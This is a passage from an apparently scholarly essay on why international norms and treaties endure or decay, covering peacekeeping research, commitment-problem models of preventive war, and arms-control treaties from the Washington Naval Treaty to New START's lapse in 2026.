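The Soviet state therefore plainly failed the test, and the usual mechanisms did not help. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, had trained as a physician. He later said he had believed that the Americans were also running a secret programme, which is how an assurance game breaks down when neither side can check. Still, the lies about the meat are some evidence for the norm, since Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in governments' excuses as well as their conduct. Soviet leaders knew that the world regarded these weapons as shameful, which led them to hide the programme but not to stop it.

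Nobody has shown that the United States ran a similar programme after 1975, although no inspector was watching it either. But President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. His advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by keeping the rule. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study defences against it, and American officials disagreed about whether the treaty allowed this.

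### How norms decay

Finnemore and Sikkink warn that many norms never reach the tipping point, but they say little about how an established norm is lost. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) examines this through the ban on torture, which the United States had written into its own law by the route Koh describes. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA waterboarded prisoners. In August 2002, lawyers at the Justice Department advised that only pain as severe as that of organ failure or death amounted to torture. Their job was to ensure compliance, and they used their position to permit the breach. McKeown argues that a norm can go through its life cycle in reverse. Revisionists inside one government attack it first, their example emboldens others, and whether to follow the norm, which nobody used to debate, becomes an ordinary policy choice.

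The reversal was incomplete. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to methods in the army's field manual. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann offer one reason in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). They distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Arguments about application are normal and can strengthen a norm by making it clearer, while arguments against its validity weaken it. The Bush administration claimed that its methods were not torture, never that it had a right to torture. But the 2002 definition shows a weakness in the distinction, because a government can interpret a rule so narrowly that little of it remains.

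Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), put more weight on what happens after a breach. If nobody punishes the first violators, others follow, and the norm can unravel the way it spread. The rules on submarine warfare unravelled within a few years. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in safety before sinking it, and most naval powers accepted it, including Germany. Germany was ignoring it by 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the US Navy had done the same.

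If Panke and Petersohn are right, internalization reduces the number of parties who have to be watched, but someone must still respond when a party openly breaks the rule.

The land-mine ban is now under similar strain. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. The treaty allows withdrawal, so they broke no rule, but they had kept to the ban only until mines seemed useful again. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay. It had hosted the negotiations on the treaty in 1997, while Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, so national identity may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300.

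## Whether guarantees and treaty terms cause lasting peace

If a settlement with a buffer zone and foreign troops holds for thirty years, an institutionalist will credit the buffer zone and Walter will credit the troops. A realist can reply that the parties accepted both because neither wanted another war, so the peace would have lasted anyway. Statistical studies can test these claims because many settlements fail. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019) cites a count of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, most of them in civil wars. Only 58 percent of the agreements ended the violence for at least five years.

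### The selection problem

Outsiders choose where to send peacekeepers and the parties choose which terms to sign, which makes it hard to tell whether peacekeepers or terms cause peace to last. This is a selection problem, which arises whenever the reason for giving a treatment also affects the result. For example, hospital patients die more often than people who stay at home, but this does not show that hospitals kill people, because doctors mostly admit those who are already ill.

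The invented figures below show how misleading selection can be. Of 100 truces, 50 are easy to keep and 50 are hard. Peacekeepers go to 50 of the 100 and raise each one's chance of lasting by exactly 10 percentage points.

| Truces that last | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Hard cases | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| All cases, if peacekeepers go to 40 hard and 10 easy ones | 58% | 72% | −14 |
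| All cases, if peacekeepers go to 10 hard and 40 easy ones | 82% | 48% | +34 |

A researcher who ignores the difficulty of cases will conclude that peacekeepers do harm if they go mostly to hard cases, and will estimate more than three times their real effect if they go mostly to easy ones. Sending them mostly to easy cases would produce a 24-point gap between cases with and without peacekeepers even if they had no effect.

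The usual remedy is to compare cases of similar difficulty, which researchers must first measure. They can count deaths and earlier wars, but they cannot observe a leader's private plan to rearm, and the governments that send the troops may know more about such plans than researchers do.

### Cease-fires between states

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, tested whether the terms of a cease-fire affect how long it lasts, in a sample of 48 cease-fires in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at a given moment if it has lasted until then. The method can include peace that is still holding, even though its final duration is unknown.

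To deal with selection, Fortna controlled for things that make peace easier or harder whatever the parties sign, such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong the two sides were. Stronger agreements still lasted longer. The terms that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeeping, and joint commissions where the two sides settle disputes. These terms can make an attack harder, show each side what the other is doing, and stop an accidental clash from turning into a war.

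Fortna also asked which wars produced strong agreements. *Peace Time*, her 2004 book on the same question, finds that states usually put more effort into peace-building where peace is hardest to keep. If so, simply comparing strong agreements with weak ones would understate what the terms achieve, as in the third row of the table.

Israel and Syria illustrate the argument because they tried different terms at different times. Their 1949 armistice left demilitarized zones whose ownership they disputed, and quarrels over farming and water there led to repeated clashes before the 1967 war. After the 1973 war they agreed on a buffer zone under United Nations troops, with limits on the forces each side kept behind it. That line stayed quiet for decades, until Israel moved troops into the zone in December 2024 after the Syrian government fell. But other things had changed too. Israel had held the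 Golan Heights since 1967, and once Egypt made peace in 1979, Syria would have had to fight without its main ally.

Later researchers extended Fortna's data back to 1914 and disagreed about whether stronger agreements help peace last. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied peace after all cease-fires between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, studied the same years and found that stronger agreements stabilize peace.

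Chiba estimated the strength of an agreement and the length of the peace together, to allow for hidden difficulties that could affect both. He also let the effect of the terms change over time, because an average over the whole period could hide an effect that appears late. Just after a war, the two sides roughly agree on who would win the next one, so the terms make little difference. Later, events may upset that shared view, and the terms then start to matter. But Chiba's correction depends on an assumption about how the hidden difficulties are related, which cannot be fully tested with the data. With so few wars to study, the choice of method can decide the result, so the evidence that strong terms cause peace between states is suggestive but not conclusive.

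### Truces and governments imposed from outside

Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen's *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) studied truces between states after 1945 and found that those reached under pressure from third parties were significantly more likely to fail. Their explanation draws on Fearon's point about private information. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and without outside pressure, a war usually ends when both sides expect similar results from further fighting. An outsider who stops the war early can leave one side believing it would have won.

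The first Arab–Israeli war fits this account, since the United Nations arranged a truce in June 1948 and the fighting resumed four weeks later. The 1973 war fits less well, since the United States and the Soviet Union pressed for the cease-fire, yet Egypt and Israel have not fought a war since. But the United States spent the next several years brokering a treaty between them and then paid both large amounts of aid.

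Selection is a problem here too, because outsiders have to press hardest when the parties least want to stop fighting. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) reports that other studies find no effect of pressure on how long peace lasts, and suggests that the effect depends on how heavy the pressure was. Kyle Beardsley reports a similar weakness in mediated settlements. These results qualify the case for outside enforcement but don't refute it, because Walter's guarantor protects a bargain the parties have already made, while the outsiders in these studies often stopped a war before the parties had reached a bargain.

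The most drastic form of outside enforcement is to replace the enemy's government. Lo and colleagues found strong evidence that peace lasts longer after wars that end this way. The effect faded over time when the victor installed a puppet, but not when it installed a democracy. A contributor to H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, explains that leaders change on both sides and the old disputes come back.

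West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the obvious successes, and they show why the finding is hard to interpret. The Allies could impose democracy there because they had won completely, and such a defeat discourages another war by itself. Both countries also soon shared an enemy with their occupiers. Outside this small group of wars, the record is poor. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* covers a wider set of interventions and finds that imposed regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Rwanda and Uganda, for example, helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997 and were at war with him the next year.

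### Peacekeepers after civil wars

The evidence on peacekeepers in civil wars is stronger. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Fortna studied cease-fires in civil wars between 1989 and 1999 and found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was most fragile. After controlling for this, she estimated that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

She then interviewed government officials and former rebels in Mozambique and Sierra Leone, which had peacekeepers, and in Bangladesh, which had none after the conflict in its Chittagong Hill Tracts. Lightly armed missions that the parties had agreed to did at least as well as missions with authority to use force. This suggests that peacekeepers help largely by passing on information, preventing accidents and giving former rebels a way into politics. Walter's theory puts more weight on a guarantor's ability to punish.

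In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched each conflict that received a UN mission with conflicts that had similar measured characteristics but received none, and discarded cases with no close counterpart. UN missions that arrived after a civil war had ended made peace last longer, but missions sent into a continuing war had no detectable effect on ending it. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between conflicts. Fortna's first step suggests that these differences probably make missions look less effective than they are, because outsiders seem to pick hard cases. However, Dwyer found that outsiders prefer to guarantee settlements the fighters already want, which could make outside help look more effective than it is.

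Walter had also returned to the selection problem in a 1999 article. She re-examined the 17 civil wars in which the sides had negotiated, and found that the parties carried out their agreements when foreign troops arrived and abandoned them when the troops left. This is better evidence than her original correlation, because a hidden cause could explain the pattern only if it changed when the deployments did.

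Greig and Diehl's *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma* (2005) finds that the presence of peacekeepers makes a political settlement less likely, though this effect is clearer in conflicts between states than within them. UN troops have been in Cyprus since 1964. They did not prevent the Turkish invasion of 1974, and although the line between the two sides has been mostly calm since then, the island is still divided. When the fighting stops, the parties are under less pressure to compromise. Whether peacekeeping there has succeeded depends on whether the goal is to resolve the dispute or only to contain it.

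The terms of civil-war settlements seem to matter too. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 settlements signed between 1945 and 1998 and found that peace lasted longer when the parties divided power in more ways. Sharing military command and territory was linked to longer peace, but sharing cabinet posts was not. Kane notes that later studies have mostly found the same. This fits the idea of a commitment problem, because a president can dismiss a minister more easily than he can disarm a region with its own troops. However, rebels strong enough to win such terms may also have been strong enough to deter an attack without them.

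*State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* examined civil-war agreements signed between 1985 and 2004, and argues that peace lasts when the foreign states that backed each side are satisfied with the outcome. It infers their satisfaction from improving economic and political ties with the country. But those ties may result from the prospect of peace, since foreigners trade more with a country they expect to stay peaceful. The study contrasts Mozambique, where the first agreement held, with Angola, where three failed before one that the United States supported succeeded in 2002. The Angolan army had killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, a few weeks before that agreement, and his death may explain its success better than American support does.

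*Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026) compares 34 civil-war agreements from 1989 to 2012, half of them successful, over the fifteen years after signing. It looks for combinations of conditions that went with success, including how fully the parties carried out the agreement. This condition partly overlaps with the outcome, because a return to war stops the parties from carrying out the agreement. The paper does not claim to show what caused peace.

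### Why alliances look reliable in one study and unreliable in another

Alliances are a more direct test of guarantees, because each member promises in advance what it will do if war comes. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds studied alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944. Members kept their promises about three times in four. They broke them more often when their power or political system had changed since signing. Great powers and non-democracies also broke them more often, which Leeds suggests is because they lose less by doing so.

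Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), and found that members kept only 50 percent of their commitments. The rate was 66 percent before the end of the Second World War and 22 percent afterwards, so most of the gap between the two studies comes from the years that Leeds left out.

The growth of large regional pacts is one likely reason for the later drop. The Arab League's defence treaty of 1950 obliges every member to help any other that is attacked. When Israel fought Syria or Egypt, each distant member that did not help could add a separate violation to the count. States also honoured defence pacts less often than neutrality pacts, which usually require a state only to stay out of the war.

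Both rates have a deeper problem, because aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies will probably do nothing. Suppose 90 of 100 alliances are reliable, and aggressors attack a member of 2 of the reliable ones and 6 of the other 10. Allies would then honour their promises in only 2 of 8 wars, a recorded rate of 25 percent. NATO's record against the Soviet Union does not appear in such a count, because the Soviet Union never attacked a member. A low rate of fulfilment in war is therefore weak evidence that guarantees fail to deter.

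### Treaties and organizations in general

In *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties outside trade and finance often miss their aims. Enforcement mechanisms seemed able to help, while transparency rules, complaint procedures and oversight bodies did not. Treaties that worked seemed to do so early, through socialization among governments rather than slow legal processes. The finding on enforcement gives some support to Downs and colleagues, and the finding on socialization gives some to Finnemore and Sikkink.

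It measures whether treaties achieve their aims, not how long they last, and it inherits the selection problems of the studies it combines. Trade agreements are the most likely to contain enforcement, and they also give exporters in each country a reason to lobby for compliance. A well-known dispute shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effects from other causes. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted this duty were much less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund encouraged governments to sign only after they had removed their restrictions, and that most of the effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still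 found an effect.

The same question applies to the form of an agreement. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that American agreements approved by the Senate outlast those that presidents conclude on their own authority. He attributes this to the political effort of winning Senate approval, which signals commitment to the other side. But presidents are more likely to send the Senate agreements that already have broad support, which could also explain why those agreements last.

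International organizations are less permanent than they are reputed to be. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organizations and finds that more than a third of those founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. A follow-up study the next year found that outside shocks such as wars were a leading cause of these endings, and that new organizations, small ones and those without a strong central staff were the most vulnerable. But governments may give large budgets and staffs to the organizations they already value, so hiring more staff would not necessarily help an organization survive.

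An organization's survival is also weak evidence that it does anything. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified international economic organizations by how active they were. About half were working properly, roughly a tenth were dead, and the rest still existed but made little progress towards their goals.

### How far the findings apply to great powers

The best-supported finding is that peacekeepers help after civil wars, but it is also the hardest to apply elsewhere. Great powers do not need to disarm completely to make peace with each other, so they seldom face the danger that Walter described. No outside force could protect one from another, and five of them can veto any UN mission. Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found in 2003 that the larger a country's army is, the less likely the UN is to send a mission there. Even among civil wars, success in one place is a poor guide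 to another, because reassurance is not enough where fighters are greedy as well as afraid. USIP's *International Implementation of Peace Agreements in Civil Wars*, a study of sixteen cases by a research institute funded by the US Congress, found no reason to expect methods that worked in Guatemala or Namibia to work in Bosnia or Sierra Leone.

The studies of cease-fires between states are a closer comparison for an agreement on advanced AI, since neither side had to give up its army. Demilitarized zones and joint commissions also need no guarantor. But only a few of the wars in these samples were between great powers, and the studies measured whether war resumed, while a treaty that limits weapons can fail completely without a war.

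The Korean armistice of July 1953 is one of the few cases in which great powers, the United States and China, fought each other directly and then signed detailed terms. It created a demilitarized zone four kilometres wide and a joint commission. It also barred both sides from bringing in new types of weapon, and teams from four neutral countries were to check. The inspections soon broke down, and each side accused the other of cheating. In 1957 the American-led command announced that it would no longer observe the weapons limit, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in early 1958. The cease-fire line has held for more than seventy years, helped by an American alliance with the South and troops stationed there.

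## Whether a settlement can survive a shift in power

The Korean cease-fire line has outlasted a large change in the strength of the two sides. North Korea was probably richer per person than the South into the 1960s, and the South's economy is now more than fifty times the size of the North's. Realists expect a settlement to last about as long as the distribution of power behind it, so they have to explain why this one held. Models of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, offer the most exact account of when a shift in power breaks a settlement.

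### Why a declining state may fight now

Fearon set out the argument in 1995, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized it. Two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning a war today, and p′ its chance from the next period onwards. Let c be each side's cost of war, spread evenly over all later periods. As before, δ is the weight on the next period. The declining state fights now if

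p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c).

The left side is the average value of fighting per period. The winner takes all the benefits forever, so the state expects p, minus the c it loses by fighting. The right side is the most it can expect from peace. Its rival can give it everything today, which is worth 1 but counts for only 1 − δ of the total. From the next period on, the rival will concede only p′ − c, which will then be just enough to prevent a war. The rival would promise more now, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

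Suppose δ is 0.9, p is 0.7 and c is 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6, so the state will accept 60 percent of the benefits if the balance of power isn't going to change. For each percentage point it expects its chance of winning to fall, it must receive nine more percentage points of the benefits today.

| Expected fall in its chance of winning | Share it must receive today |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 2 points | 78% |
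| 4 points | 96% |
| 6 points | 114% |

The rival cannot hand over more than everything, so a fall of more than about 4.4 points in one period leads to war.

In this account the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but controlling more oil would have given it great bargaining power. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it had rearmed. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

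The model assumes that each state acts as one person, that both know all the numbers, that war settles the matter for good and that neither side can borrow against the future. It also assumes that the rising state makes all the offers and so keeps everything the two save by not fighting. If the declining state kept that saving in later periods, it would receive p′ + c instead of p′ − c, and only a fall of more than about 24 points would make war certain. Under Powell's general condition, which uses these more generous terms, war is unavoidable, however the two sides bargain, when power shifts in one period by more than they save by keeping the peace. For a fall of between 4 and 24 points, the outcome depends on which side has more bargaining power.

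Powell shows that the same condition, a sudden shift in power, explains Fearon's other commitment problems. A gunslinger who decides not to shoot first gives the advantage to his opponent. Giving up land can also shift power suddenly. Fearon found that a state can give up territory slice by slice without a war, provided that each slice changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes a danger when the territory includes a mountain pass or river line whose loss changes the odds all at once.

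### Speed as well as size

A state's power can decline a lot without war if the decline is slow enough. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If the whole fall happens in one period, the state fights. If the fall is spread evenly over eight periods, the state loses about six percentage points in each and still fights at the start. Over twelve periods it loses about four points in each, and its rival can always compensate it. Eight periods are enough only if the decline starts at 4.4 points per period or less and then speeds up, because a weaker state will settle for less, which leaves its rival more to offer.

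Krainin (2015) adds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Under Powell's more generous terms, a fall of 30 points over two periods makes war certain, although neither half would do so alone. A government that looks only at next year's change may therefore miss the danger.

It is less clear how common such shifts are. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that his condition seems to require a very large shift, and that a state which sees itself falling behind can spend more on arms. The declining state's war plans may also matter. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, and argues that war is likely when the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre, while a state that expects a war of attrition lets the shift pass. In the model's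 terms, the second state expects a higher c. Twelve cases are a weak basis for a general rule, but the finding fits the idea that a shift is more dangerous when the declining state expects less damage from war.

### How the parties can adjust

One remedy is to renegotiate, though fixed terms can survive a modest shift. If war would cause each side losses equal to a tenth of the value in dispute, and the odds are steady, an even split holds as long as each state's chance of winning stays between 40 and 60 percent. Outside that range, one state would do better by fighting unless the terms change. The more damaging war is, the larger the shift that fixed terms can survive.

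Compensation is a second possibility. Fearon points to the old European practice by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well. The rising state has a reason to do this, because giving away part of its new strength may save it from attack. Outsiders can also help with loans or foreign aid, which Powell notes increase what the rising state can offer today. In the example, if outsiders increased today's benefits by half, the declining state could tolerate a fall of 10 points instead of 4.4.

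The rising state can also prevent its future advantage by limiting its own strength in a way that is hard to undo. This raises p′ directly, so the declining state doesn't have to trust a promise about how its rival will bargain later. A limit on weapons is itself only a promise, but a scrapped warship takes years to replace. Arms limits can also remove a different motive for war. Powell describes a state that could deter its rival indefinitely but finds this so expensive that it would rather fight one war than keep paying. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to Dulles that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

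### Gilpin on whole orders

Gilpin reasoned similarly about international orders, in which rivals gradually catch up with the dominant state. As its lead shrinks, the dominant state can try to raise more money to defend the order, cut its commitments to match its means, or fight its challenger while it still has the advantage. Gilpin thought that great wars had usually resolved the problem, because raising more money is hard to sustain and cutting commitments can look like weakness.

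Gilpin and Powell disagree about which state has reason to start a war. Gilpin's challenger attacks once it expects to gain more than it loses. In Powell's basic model, the rising state always prefers to make concessions to avoid war, because it can get better terms later without fighting. Gilpin therefore has to explain why the challenger would not wait, for example because the dominant state refuses to renegotiate.

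Britain did renegotiate with the United States, whose economy had overtaken its own in the late nineteenth century. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal. Two years later the British judge on a joint tribunal sided with the Americans over the Alaskan border, against Canada's claim. Britain also brought warships home from the Americas. The two countries did not fight, but Britain's fear of Germany made these concessions easier, and it might not have made them to a rival with a different language and form of government. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 also changed the international order without a war between great powers, which Gilpin's theory gave little reason to expect.

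### Changing power and renewed war

In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner tested three explanations for why former enemies fight again after an interstate war: the last war left issues unresolved, nobody enforces the settlement, or one side comes to want better terms. The third explanation had the most support. Peace was more likely to fail when the balance of capabilities had changed since the war, which gives the side that has grown relatively stronger a reason to demand more.

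The models predict this if the parties do not adjust the terms in time, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the usual measures of capability count things like soldiers, steel and population, so they capture changes that have already happened, whereas a declining state in Powell's model acts on the changes it expects. Second, a government that has decided on war will usually build up its army beforehand, and the change in capabilities is then a result of the decision. Werner's result supports a link between power shifts and war, but it is weaker evidence that the shifts came first.

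Arms treaties can be studied more closely because they are written attempts to fix the future balance, and historians can trace the decisions that ended them.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The parties scrapped ships and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure but accepted 60, partly because the Americans and British agreed not to fortify most of their western Pacific islands further. The Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, saw that the alternative was an arms race against a far larger economy, and reasoned that the treaty kept the United States from building a lead that Japan could not match.

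Opponents in the Japanese navy treated the ratio as an insult. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted further limits in 1930, over the naval staff's objections, a nationalist shot him, and he died the following year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai, in 1932. The navy then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. Japan demanded equality, the United States and Britain refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

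Domestic politics best explains why Japan left the naval treaty. The balance of power had not shifted against Japan under the treaty. The United States had built fewer ships than it was allowed, so Japan was closer to the American navy in 1934 than the ratio implied. Aircraft were beginning to threaten battleships, but new technology had not made the terms obsolete. The Japanese officers who opposed the limits, however, gained influence and money when the treaty ended. Powell models a related case, in which a faction chooses war because victory would help it keep power, even though its country as a whole would do better with a bargain.

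Powell's main model explains what happened next. In July 1940 the US Congress voted to expand the fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their navy would fall from about 70 percent of the American navy's strength to about 30 percent by 1944. Japan attacked in December 1941. The American oil embargo that summer had given it another reason to hurry, but the naval decline was the kind of fast, foreseeable shift that makes waiting unattractive. The treaty Japan had abandoned would have slowed that decline.

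### The ABM Treaty, 1972–2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that if either could shield its whole territory, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each. The United States closed its site two years later. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow, and admitted the violation in 1989.

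The treaty survived that breach and President Reagan's plans for a space-based shield, but it ended little more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40 percent in the 1990s, so the United States had less to fear from a Russian response. North Korea's launch of a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 gave supporters of missile defence a new argument. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia would not agree. President Bush, whose party had long wanted a national missile defence, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

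Technology explains less of the withdrawal than one might expect, because the interceptors had a mixed record in tests and the first ones entered service only in 2004. The shift in power meant that the United States had little to lose by withdrawing, and domestic politics led it to do so. A different president might well have kept negotiating.

In the model, a weaker party accepts worse terms after a shift in power, and Russia did so at first. President Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and the two countries signed a new treaty on warheads in May 2002. In 2018 he presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a hypersonic glider, and blamed the withdrawal for them. This response came sixteen years after the withdrawal, too late to deter it.

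### New START, 2011–2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). It lapsed on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but both sides said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said American intelligence could tell whether Russia was complying.

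In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but, according to a Kremlin aide, the United States never formally replied. The United States objected that the treaty left out China. Secretary of State Rubio wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). China replied that its forces were not on the same level and that asking it to join was neither fair nor reasonable. Russia wanted any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

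After New START expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said an informal extension was hard to imagine. Washington and Moscow agreed to resume contacts between their armed forces and to start arms talks soon. In July a Russian envoy was still blaming Washington for the treaty's end, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). By late September Peskov was complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

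A shift in power explains the end of New START better than it explains the end of the Washington treaty, but the growing power, China, was outside the agreement. A limit on two countries' arsenals looks less attractive to one of them when a third is building quickly. Technology played a smaller part, as Russia had developed weapons that New START didn't cover, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon. But China's growth doesn't explain why the United States passed up a one-year freeze. China had more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, and one year would have changed little. Trump chose not to accept the freeze, and the war in Ukraine had already ended most of the cooperation that might have made an extension easy.

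China's refusal shows that rising states will not always restrain themselves. In Fearon's model, a rising state gives up some of its future strength to avoid being attacked. But a preventive war against a nuclear-armed China would be so destructive that Beijing has little reason to make concessions to prevent one. Nuclear weapons make a shift in power less likely to end in war, but they also weaken the rising state's motive to accept limits.

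Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms since the treaty lapsed. China still insists that the other two cut their arsenals substantially first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi proposed a crisis communication channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

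## Whether compliance continues after the enforcer leaves

The power and interests of enforcers shift, just as those of the parties to a settlement do. Britain no longer patrols the Atlantic for slave ships, the Allied inspectors who oversaw Germany's disarmament went home in 1927, and most UN peacekeeping missions eventually close. The views described so far lead to different predictions about what happens next. If enforced rules turn into habits, enforcement gives the habit time to form. If settlements last only while they suit their parties, enforcement hides a bad bargain that will fail once the enforcer leaves. Stephan's warning about coercion implies that the parties may even end up less willing to comply than they were at the start.

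The repeated game shows why these possibilities are hard to tell apart while the enforcer is present. As before, the enforcer takes 4 in every later period from any cheater it discovers, shame lowers a lone cheater's payoff by 1, and cheating brings a response after one period. The table gives the smallest δ at which a government complies.

| What enforcement does | Before the enforcer arrives | While it is present | After it leaves |
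|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a sense of duty form | 0.50 | 0.25, then 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Hides a bad bargain | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Destroys a sense of duty | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A government with a δ of 0.4 complies in all three cases while the enforcer is there, but only in the top case after the enforcer leaves. In the bottom case, it would have complied throughout if the enforcer had never come.

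### Peace that outsiders pressed for

In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and found that mediation helps enemies settle on terms both can accept in the short run. But as the mediator's influence fades and the enemies' demands change, they may be left with a less durable agreement than they would have reached on their own. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarize his results as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years and a higher risk after that. They also note that Werner's 1999 study found no effect of mediation on how long peace lasts after a war.

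The pattern is more consistent with mediation delaying relapse than with a difference in the conflicts alone. Mediators may take on harder conflicts, but those should also relapse early, and the mediated ones did better at first.

Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, blames leverage, meaning the threats and promises of aid that some mediators use. Leverage gives the parties a reason to sign that disappears when the mediator loses interest. It can also keep a government negotiating when its opponent is only stalling. He therefore recommends leverage mainly for stopping mass killing, and less of it where the aim is a peace that can sustain itself.

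One of Beardsley's examples is Rwanda. Outsiders pressed the government and the rebels into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, which arrived late and was weaker than expected. Hutu extremists, who had been left out of the talks, carried out the genocide of 1994. Beardsley points out that the civil war had been far less dangerous to civilians than what followed. But Rwanda could also support Walter's argument, since the outsiders failed to deliver the guarantee the agreement depended on.

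In Bosnia, mediation without much leverage failed for years before American pressure, backed by NATO bombing, produced the Dayton Accords in 1995. Foreign troops have remained ever since, so nobody knows whether the agreement would survive without them.

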